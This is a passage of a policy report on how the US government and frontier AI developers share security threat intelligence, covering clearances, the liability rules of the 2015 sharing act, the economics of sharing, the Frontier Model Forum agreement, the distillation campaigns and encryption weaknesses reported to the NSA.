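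Such a group could also share a room for reading classified material. MITRE recommends more government-run rooms that several companies can use, and a 2025 defense law set up a pilot that lets small contractors and universities rent classified systems instead of building them. Better administration can also help. A Pentagon official told the ISOO committee that an Air Force pilot had cut the time needed to approve access to especially sensitive intelligence by 60 to 80 percent. This is the clearest reported result of all these efforts, but it covers only one of the waits, and the Pentagon measured it itself.

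Automated systems can use some intelligence without any employee seeing it. According to Kalka, DC3's automatic blocking at contractors' firewalls draws partly on government information. Nobody at the company has to know why an address is considered dangerous. But secret indicators have a poor record, as the 2011 pilot and CISA's abandoned classified feed showed.

### When the Pentagon dropped the clearance requirement

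A change to the Defense Industrial Base program offers a rough test of how much clearances limit sharing. On April 11, 2024, the Defense Department stopped requiring members to have a facility clearance. If clearances had been the main obstacle, membership should have risen sharply.

According to the Federal Register's *Department of Defense (DoD)'s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2024), about 12,000 companies were eligible for the program under the old rule, and about 1,000 had joined. The new rule made another 68,000 eligible, and the Department of Defense assumed that a tenth of the total, or 8,000 companies, would apply. It also saw signs of unmet demand, since 45 percent of the 266 applicants in 2022 had been ineligible.

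Host reports that the program had 1,300 members by May 2026. That is 30 percent more than before the rule, but only a sixth of the forecast. The share of eligible companies that belonged fell from about 8 percent to under 2 percent. At the 2022 rate, about 550 companies would have applied by then, so the increase of 300 members doesn't suggest a rush of new interest.

The program's own problems may explain part of this. DC3 paused admissions for a time before reopening them in 2026. According to Hive Systems' *The Death of DIBNet* (2025), it also shut down DIBNet in June 2025 to save money. Companies had used that website to report incidents and to apply to the program. Some companies that wanted to join probably couldn't, and the public figures don't show how many.

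Many small contractors may also have seen little use for the intelligence. A machine shop with one part-time computer technician can't do much with hundreds of indicators a day, even if someone there has a clearance. Low enrollment among small contractors is weak evidence about whether frontier developers would use the intelligence, because frontier developers have large security teams, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked for classified intelligence. The rule also didn't change what was classified. Newly eligible companies could join and receive unclassified reports, but they still needed someone with a clearance to read the secret ones.

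## Legal liability for companies that share

When engineers at rival developers are approached, the FBI can connect the incidents only if the companies report them. But a report creates a record that a customer, regulator or competitor might later use against the company. The company's lawyers may therefore want to read the report before it goes out, and may advise sending nothing.

### What the lawyers worry about

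Before 2015, companies hesitated to share useful threat information because they feared lawsuits, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 sunsets cyber threat sharing without a net* (2025). Customers might sue over a breach that a company disclosed, and an employee wrongly suspected of spying might sue the company for reporting the suspicion.

Regulators might also investigate. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC's evidence included employees' internal messages about weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but the security chief had been a defendant for two years by then.

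Journalists or competitors could request a company's report to the government under public-records laws. By sharing, the company might also lose legal privilege, which lets it withhold from its opponents certain communications with its lawyers and work prepared for a lawsuit. Privilege can also fail for reasons other than sharing. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

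Competitors that exchange information have to consider antitrust law. Investors may also sell a company's shares when they hear about an intrusion. SolarWinds shares fell about 40 percent in the week after the 2020 hack became public.

The 2015 sharing act addresses most of these worries, but not the one about share price. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over a company's sharing or receipt of threat information if the company followed the act's rules. This protection doesn't cover lawsuits over the breach itself, so a developer that left its weights on a badly secured server can still be sued for that even if it tells CISA who took them.

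The liability protection for receiving information also matters, because a developer might fear being held liable for failing to act on a warning. The act creates no duty to act on warnings, but a customer could still argue under other laws that ignoring one was negligent.

### What the act covers

Lawyers usually call the act "CISA 2015", although it is separate from the agency CISA. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", a term much broader than the addresses and file fingerprints that security staff call indicators. The legal term covers information needed to describe or identify:

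- malicious scouting of a computer system
- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a weakness
- the weakness itself
- a way to trick a legitimate user into helping an attacker
- the remote control of hacked machines
- the harm from an incident, including what the attackers took
- any other feature of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

The act also covers defensive measures, such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack. In both cases, the company's purpose in sharing must be to protect a computer system or the information on it.

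Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat, or it loses the act's protections. With a phishing email, for example, it can usually share the sender's address but not the recipients' names. Civil-liberties groups considered this duty too weak, but recent inspector general reviews haven't found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

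The fullest explanation of these rules is the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). It advises against handing over whole hard drives or bulk network logs, because much of that data probably isn't an indicator. A company should extract the relevant parts, which takes time during an emergency.

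The guidance is more permissive about naming other companies. If a developer finds an intruder using a login it gave to only one service company, and confirms that the login leaked from that company, it can name the company in its report. A cloud provider can tell the government which of its customers an attacker has reached, so that someone can warn them. These examples fit attacks through suppliers and cloud partners well, but the guidance has no legal force and a court could read the act differently.

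### Why it matters who gets the report first

Congress made DHS, CISA's parent department, the main channel for sharing information with the government. A company can use Automated Indicator Sharing, a web form or an ordinary email to CISA, and it doesn't have to mention the act. If it gives the same information to the FBI or NSA first, it generally isn't protected from lawsuits over the sharing, even if the agency forwards the information to DHS immediately.

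| Protection under the act | Sent to CISA | Sent first to the FBI or NSA | Sent to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield against lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Permission to share despite conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Doesn't arise |
| No loss of privilege or trade secret protection | Yes | Yes | No such provision |
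| Limits on use by regulators | Yes | Yes | Doesn't arise |
| Antitrust exemption | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Yes |

There are two exceptions. A company keeps its liability protection when it discusses a threat with another agency after sending the indicator through DHS, and when it reports a threat to its federal regulator. Frontier developers have no dedicated federal regulator, so the first exception is more useful to them. For example, a developer could email CISA a description of an intruder's malware and then call the FBI about it.

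The lack of liability protection probably matters little for most reports to the FBI. The act doesn't restrict companies from reporting crimes, and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice say that telling law enforcement about cyber threats generally doesn't raise liability issues. The NSA is a harder case because it isn't a law enforcement agency. A developer enrolled in its contractor program might answer an analyst's question with information it has never sent to CISA. Other laws protect some reports that defense contractors must make, but they may not protect a voluntary answer.

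Congress evidently wanted a civilian agency to receive companies' reports first. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lets the president add a second recipient outside DHS, but not in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Reporting through CISA doesn't keep the information from the FBI or NSA, because DHS passes reports on automatically, but it does give the company better legal protection.

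### Limits on what others can do with a report

Agencies must withhold shared indicators from public-records requests. They can't use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action against it, but they can use them to help write cybersecurity rules. A regulator could also learn about the same breach from a customer or a newspaper and investigate on that basis.

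Prosecutors can use information shared under the 2015 sharing act in certain criminal cases, including espionage and trade secret theft, which suits a developer that wants the government to pursue a thief. Unlike the act, a separate program for protected critical infrastructure information stops others from using what a company submits directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange threat indicators and help each other respond. Their antitrust risk was probably already low, since federal antitrust officials said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause problems. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans. Three developers could safely compare an intruder's malware, but they would need to be more careful about agreeing to refuse the same customers.

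### Four things an AI developer might report

Because the act predates generative AI, it fits some of the information that AI developers might share much better than the rest.

| Information | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder's tools | Yes |
| Suspicions about a named employee | Mostly not, though evidence from computer systems may qualify |
| Patterns of distillation accounts | Unclear |
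| Results of a model's security tests | Flaws in computer systems, yes; jailbreaks, unclear; dangerous abilities, generally not |

The guidance clearly covers information about an intruder's tools and methods, including malware, how the intruder got in and moved through the network, which files the intruder reached and how the intruder took them. It also lets an engineering company say what type of files it lost. A developer could therefore report that someone had copied its weights, and how, without sharing any part of the model.

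Suspicions about an employee don't fit the act's definitions well. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system", meaning roughly a computer or network. A rumor that an engineer has met a foreign intelligence officer doesn't describe such an action, and a report of a recording device hidden in a conference room probably doesn't either. The category for misled users covers only those who help an attacker "unwittingly", so it excludes someone who takes a bribe. The guidance also lists personnel files among the records unlikely to relate directly to a threat.

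The act could protect a company that shares computer evidence. It would probably cover logs of Linwei Ding's copying at Google, perhaps with the account name attached, but probably not information about his job discussions in China. A developer can still report its suspicions to the FBI, but if it accuses the wrong person, its protection comes from other laws, which vary by state. The act also doesn't protect a company that fires an employee because of a government warning.

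Accounts used for distillation are the hardest to classify. The act excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Someone who opens accounts, pays for them and trains a rival model on the answers may have done little more than break the developer's terms. The developer could argue that its business customers haven't signed a consumer agreement, but it would still have to show an unauthorized effort to harm the security or confidentiality of its systems or information. This would be easier to show if the distillers had used stolen logins or bypassed technical limits.

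The evidence can include users' questions, which may contain private information, and the guidance urges particular care with anything users write. If the material isn't an indicator, the act doesn't override privacy laws that might forbid sharing it. A list of suspicious accounts that one developer sends to another could look like a customer list, which the antitrust exemption doesn't cover. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

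The act covers weaknesses as well as attacks, so a developer can report a flaw that a security test finds in the servers holding the weights, even if nobody has exploited it. The act probably also covers a trick that makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files. But a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may not defeat a "security control" in the act's sense, because the model's refusal wasn't protecting a computer system or the information on it. A finding that the model can produce such instructions is even further from the definition.

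If Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 counted as an indicator and Amazon shared it under the act, officials couldn't use it to regulate Anthropic's lawful activities. But they could argue that a jailbreak isn't an indicator, or that they had relied on other information.

The act therefore clearly protects reports about hacking tools, which developers can often get from commercial sources, but only weakly protects reports about suspected insiders, where a tip to the government could be more useful. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO's experts considered uncertainty about liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. The table suggests that this uncertainty exists and is greater for distillation and jailbreaks than for ordinary intrusions.

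### What listed companies must tell investors

Publicly traded companies may also have to announce a theft. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business, but it can omit technical details that would hinder the company's response.

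Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are publicly traded, and Anthropic has filed to list its shares. For a company whose main product is its models, the theft of its newest weights would almost certainly be material. Alphabet might find materiality harder to judge, because one model is a smaller part of its business. The rules also cover computers that a company uses but doesn't own, so the theft of weights from a cloud provider could count.

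Reporting an intrusion to CISA doesn't satisfy the SEC's rules or start the four-day deadline for disclosure. But a warning may lead the company to discover a theft that it then has to disclose, possibly while investigators are still watching the thief. The attorney general can delay disclosure by up to 30 days if disclosing the theft would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and can extend the delay. AT&T used this exception in 2024 after hackers took records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company announced the theft in July, 12 weeks after learning of it.

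A developer would need to request such a delay quickly, so it helps to know in advance whom to call at the FBI. If the delay runs out before the investigation ends, the developer may have to reveal that it has noticed the theft, even if the intelligence behind the discovery stays secret.

### What happened when protection lapsed

Congress gave the act a ten-year life and then let it expire, which provides a rough test of how much companies depend on it.

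| Dates | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| To September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed until Congress renewed it |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed until Congress renewed it |
| February 3 to December 11, 2026 | In force under two further extensions |

Companies could still lawfully share information during the gaps, but with less protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry. But CISA's guidance still lists both gaps, according to Bureaucracy Times, so a cautious lawyer might not count on protection for information shared in October 2025.

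Sharing slowed during the first gap but didn't collapse, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The security chief of the health industry's ISAC reported that companies were less willing to share with the government, and that the FBI, DHS and CISA seemed to be sharing less in return. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said companies were involving lawyers more often before sharing.

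These are accounts from people in the industry, not measurements. The government was shut down for the same six weeks, and CISA had already lost many of its staff, either of which could explain why agencies sent out less. The extra legal reviews are better evidence, since a shutdown wouldn't make a company consult its own lawyers.

Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding their sharing. He also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he blamed on smaller budgets and staff. His view deserves some weight because he runs a sharing group and wants the act renewed. But his members already had agreements and were used to working together, so a developer just starting to share might react differently.

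Wiley credits the act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon. It cites the FBI's Brett Leatherman, who said that carriers had helped contain the hackers by inviting FBI technical teams into their networks. His account suggests that cooperation helps in general, but it doesn't show that the carriers would have refused to cooperate without the act.

CISA could provide better evidence by publishing how many indicators each participant in Automated Indicator Sharing sent before, during and after the first gap. The total alone could mislead, because one company sends so much of it.

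### The fight over renewal

The latest extension, in a September 2026 funding bill, moved the law's expiry to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Short renewals make it difficult for companies to plan, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A developer can finish negotiating a sharing agreement only weeks before the law behind it expires.

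The House passed a defense bill on July 22 that would extend the act through 2035. The Senate's version, which failed a procedural vote on July 14, has no such extension. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the House's provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a straightforward extension. Reports through late November mention no newer vote on a long renewal.

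The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He says he would support one if it barred federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He accuses CISA the agency of suppressing speech under President Biden, which the Biden administration denied. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the act. Peters and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed a ten-year extension with no other changes.

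If the act expires again, information that companies have already shared will stay protected, but information they share after that won't be. A ten-year extension without changes would end that uncertainty for reports about malware and software flaws. But it would still be unclear whether the act covers reports about distillation and jailbreaks. That is partly why Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to update the definitions.

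## Whether both sides give as much as they get

A long renewal of the 2015 sharing act would make it safer for a developer to report an intrusion but wouldn't give the developer a reason to. A report takes staff time and reveals a weakness, and most of the benefit goes to whoever receives it. An agency faces much the same problem when it risks a source to warn a company.

### When firms free-ride

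Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out what two firms would do if each cared only about its own costs. Each firm picks the security budget that keeps its total cost lowest:

total cost = x₁ + P(x₁ + θ₂x₂) × L

Here x₁ is the firm's own spending, x₂ is its partner's, and θ₂ is the fraction of its security information that the partner shares. P is the chance of a breach, and L is the loss if one happens. Each extra dollar reduces P by less than the one before. In this simple version, a firm whose partner shares half of what it learns is as safe as if it had added half of its partner's spending to its own.

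In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is P(z) = 0.5 / (0.5z + 1)², where z is a firm's spending in millions of dollars. Two identical firms would each lose $432 million in a breach, and each can share half of its information or none. A firm on its own spends $10 million, which leaves a 1.4 percent chance of a breach and an expected loss of $6 million, so its total cost is $16 million. The table shows one firm's total cost in each case.

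| | The other firm shares | The other firm holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | $12.7 million | $16 million |
| This firm holds back | $11 million | $16 million |

If both firms share, each can cut its spending to $6.7 million. But a firm does even better if it takes the other's information and gives nothing, which economists call free-riding. Its partner must then spend the full $10 million, and the free-rider still receives half of what the partner learns. A firm gains nothing by sharing with one that holds back, and even the smallest legal bill would make sharing a loss. Both firms therefore hold back and pay $16 million, though both would have preferred to pay $12.7 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms need some added incentive to share. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident,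 and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC.

The chance of a breach is 1.4 percent in every cell of that table because the firms use each other's help to cut spending. With other formulas, sharing can make a firm safer or slightly less safe. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is better off overall, but a government that wants fewer stolen models would not be.

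*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gets a more hopeful result by adding customers' reactions to the model. Two firms sell competing products, and each chooses how much to invest in security and how much security information to share before setting its price. A firm that shares may lose business if news of its breaches leaks, but customers may trust both firms more if they know the firms cooperate on security. Without that extra trust, neither firm shares anything, but if it raises demand enough, each firm responds to the other's sharing by sharing and investing more itself.

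They also found that sharing benefits firms more when they are larger and sell similar products, partly because it reduces price competition. Frontier developers fit that description, so they seem likely to benefit. But the benefit depends on customers knowing about the cooperation, and developers would exchange warnings about spies in secret.

### A few rivals who keep meeting

In Gordon and colleagues' model, firms choose only once, whereas frontier developers deal with each other year after year. Suppose the two firms in the table face the same choice every year, and each stops sharing for good once the other holds back. Compared with going it alone, sharing saves each firm $3.3 million a year, while holding back saves $5 million once and nothing afterward. Sharing is the better choice if the arrangement has more than a one-in-three chance of lasting another year.

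That works only if each firm can see what the other shares, and a real developer can't. A rival that reports nothing may be hiding intrusions or may have had none.

A larger group can tolerate some of this uncertainty. In an invented example with six developers, honest reporting costs each of them $1 million a year and is worth $500,000 a year to each of the other five, so an honest member gains $1.5 million a year. A silent member gains $2.5 million a year until the others notice and expel it. If the agreement has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, an honest member can expect to gain $15 million in all. A silent member can expect $13.2 million if it has a 10 percent chance of being caught each year, but $17.2 million if the chance is 5 percent.

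Members might well catch a rival that stays silent about an attack one time in ten, because engineers change jobs and investigators find evidence of several victims on the same attacker's server. But a developer that expects to pull well ahead of its rivals next year has less to lose from expulsion. It might even welcome a rival's misfortune, a motive that Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out. That motive is probably weaker than usual for weight theft, since whoever steals one company's model can use it to undercut all of them.

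Sharing can also start with one firm going first. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, both firms share more when one publicly commits to sharing and the other then decides how to respond.

### What the government gains by waiting

Agencies don't compete with developers, but they have their own reasons to withhold intelligence. The best known is to protect their access to foreign networks and informants. Officials also risk more personally by sharing a warning than by withholding it. They will probably be blamed if a warning exposes a source, but may never find out that one they withheld would have stopped a theft.

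Investigators may also stay silent to build a case or prepare an operation. In July 2021 a ransomware gang attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI had secretly obtained the key to unlock the victims' files and kept it for almost three weeks, because it was planning to disrupt the gang and didn't want to tip it off. The gang went offline on its own before the FBI could act.

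The FBI might similarly want to leave a suspected spy in place at an AI developer to learn who is giving the orders. That could be a reasonable risk if the suspect can reach only ordinary documents, but a terrible one if the suspect can copy the weights. Sometimes, though, investigators have a reason to share. In the Xu Yanjun case, they needed GE Aviation's help to draw him to Europe, so they had to tell the company what he was doing.

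Sanctions can also delay a warning. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out that the government bases sanctions on records it doesn't disclose, which often include classified intelligence. Evidence that would help a developer recognize an attacker could stay in those records until officials are ready to announce a penalty.

The government also keeps some software flaws secret so it can use them for spying. It decides which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to an NSA-run secretariat, which notifies the other agencies. A board that includes the intelligence agencies, the FBI, Homeland Security and Commerce weighs the flaw's value for spying against the harm others could do with it. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells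 the product's maker within seven business days. Otherwise, the board reconsiders every year. Flaws that the government got under a secrecy agreement with a foreign partner or a seller can stay outside the process.

The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, according to its first public count, released in early 2025. Ten of them had been through the process in an earlier year, so the government had presumably kept them for a while. It didn't publish how many it was still keeping.

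The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends on how often others find it too. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 secret flaws estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 percent of them within a year. Harvard researchers, using different data, estimated 15 to 20 percent. AI systems that hunt for flaws have probably raised the rate since. A developer that runs the affected product carries this risk without knowing it. The board decides only whether to tell the product's maker, and has no routine for quietly advising an especially valuable user to disconnect the product.

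### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers have built a channel of their own. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

- flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers are, how they get in and what indicators they leave
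- dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The second category covers weight theft. Only member firms can see what the others share, and in May 2026 the members were the same six companies as in early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum was still exploring how to share information with government partners.

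The agreement lets members use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. This addresses one worry that makes rivals hold back, that a competitor will use their reports to improve its own products. The Forum's public descriptions mention no minimum contribution and no penalty for failing to share, so preventing free-riding depends on members' goodwill and their interest in keeping the arrangement going.

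In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models and systems more secure. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a House hearing in June that members also share threat intelligence through the private channel. But the Forum hasn't published how many reports members send, whether some send far more than others, or whether any report concerned an attempt to steal weights. Its concrete examples mostly concern model misuse. Jailbreaks are probably easier to share than details of intrusions, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models and reveals little about how well any of them protects its servers.

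### Distillation as a test

Distillation is the only threat to AI developers for which the public can follow the whole exchange with the government, though it isn't weight theft. The companies shared information first. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been collecting its models' answers through disguised third-party routes. On February 23, Anthropic named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI and published counts, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Google also described an attack that had sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, notes that by early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging what they knew about distillation through the Forum, though uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared.

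The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum, NSTM-4, written by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. He promised that the government would tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved", and help them coordinate and develop best practices. Writers at Lawfare, a site about national security law, were "underwhelmed" by the specific commitments.

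The NSA, CISA and FBI released public intelligence four and a half months later, on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls that report the government's most detailed public account of the problem.

| | OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | The three agencies, September 2026 |
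|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies named | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI | The same three, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI |
| American models affected | OpenAI's models and Claude | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Scale | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |
| Methods | Proxies, fraudulent accounts, jailbreaks | The same, plus shared premium subscriptions, automatic switching to another route when blocked, and checks for defensive tricks |

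Some of this was probably new to the companies. Anthropic can see a suspicious account asking Claude questions, but it can't tell from its logs which Chinese model the answers helped train. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi-K3 model, and that StepFun had used several Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4. They also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Knowing about the checks for defensive tricks is also useful, because a developer that quietly spoils its answers needs to do it more subtly if a distiller tests them for signs of tampering.

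The companies already had much of the rest. The agencies recommended three immediate actions: detecting odd accounts and prompts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information across companies. Anthropic had found its 24,000 accounts by watching their behavior, and Forum members had been sharing information since the spring. The third recommendation went further than the Forum by including cloud platforms and the resellers that bundle access to many models. It would also help xAI, the developer of Grok, which wasn't on the Forum's May list of members. The agencies' account of who did what doesn't show which findings came from spying and which came from the companies' own reports.

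The advisory also has mistakes that a developer would notice. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had made free to download. Neither error undermines the main accusation, but a company deciding whether to block a large customer would want more careful evidence.

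The agencies published some findings sooner than others. They date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024, almost two years before they named it. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so they published their finding about it within three months of the earliest date the activity could have happened. They may have briefed the companies privately before September, as the memorandum promised, but nobody has said so publicly.

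Distillation is an easier case for sharing than weight theft. The developer sees every question sent to its model, so companies had something to report before the government did. Campaigns can also run for months, so a late warning is still useful because the developer can block later questions. A developer whose weights are copied may see nothing, so the first warning would have to come from the government, before the transfer finished. The government would also risk more by giving that warning, because a foreign intelligence service may still think its operation is secret. In the distillation case, three of the accused companies had known since February that American developers were watching them.

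The advisory suggests that American agencies have some knowledge of what happens inside Chinese AI companies. If they can learn what data Kimi-K3 was trained on, they might also notice a stolen American model running at one of those companies. That would help investigators and diplomats, but would come too late for the developer to prevent the theft.

### When developers told the NSA about encryption

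In late 2026, companies gave the government information in the most sensitive known exchange. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected algorithms.

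*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the NSA about faster-than-expected progress on the mathematics behind codebreaking. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it's unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

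The New York Times reported that the NSA also asked for any further research to stay within a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which looks a lot like a reply to the request for a pause.

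The companies got public guidance in return. On December 2 the NSA urged a move to newer encryption that doesn't share the weaknesses, sooner than the companies had expected, and it followed up with specific guidelines. All three companies welcomed this, VandeHei reports. The NSA, which breaks codes itself, might have preferred to keep the weaknesses secret, but it couldn't count on that because two companies had found them independently. The NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while its joint statement with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

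This went much better than the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, since officials made a request instead of issuing an order and the two sides agreed on what to tell the public. It still shows that a developer may lose something by reporting, because the companies handed over some of their most valuable research and the government asked them to stop that research. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, so a developer that confides in the agency is dealing with something close to a regulator.

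For weight security, the most useful thing the NSA could have offered in return was whatever it knew about Chinese attempts to get at this research. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Neither side has publicly linked any of these steps to a specific NSA warning.

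## Arrangements that could work for AI developers

The NSA learned about the encryption weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them. A developer that doesn't know it is a target can't contact an agency about the threat, so it needs an arrangement that lets the agency contact it first. The White House ordered several new arrangements in 2026, but most of them don't address stolen weights.

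### What operates and what is only ordered

| Initiative | State in early December 2026 | Use against weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Operating since 2023, mainly for defense contractors | Threat intelligence and penetration tests |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Set up by mid-July 2026 | Indirect, by getting software flaws fixed |
| Super Intelligence Force | Meeting, with a report due around February 1, 2027 | Could settle disputes over releasing intelligence |
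| Partnerships under NSPM-11 | Ordered, with a deadline of October 3, 2026 | Could include warnings, staff vetting and joint testing |
| AI-ISAC | Promised in July 2025 | Planned for industries that use AI |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it contains no instruction to warn developers about spies.

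The order did create the clearinghouse, which the Treasury Department leads with the White House's cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Because AI systems can now find huge numbers of software flaws, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, checks that the flaws are real and decides which to fix first. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the clearinghouse included developers of open-source models but didn't name them. Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI developers run much of the same software as everyone else, so learning which products have flaws may help them close some of the routes a thief could use, though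 the clearinghouse doesn't tell them who is planning to exploit those flaws.

Under another part of the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The agencies must protect what they receive, including from insiders. The Congressional Research Service still warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems could give attackers a new target.

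National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed three days after the order, comes much closer to what developers asked for. It gave the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. According to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), these partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint testing, help with vetting staff, and stronger data center security. Because of the word "may", an agency could meet the deadline with a research project and share no intelligence.

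Trump also told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. IAPS had asked for a priority on foreign operations against American developers instead, which would be more likely to reveal a theft before it happened.

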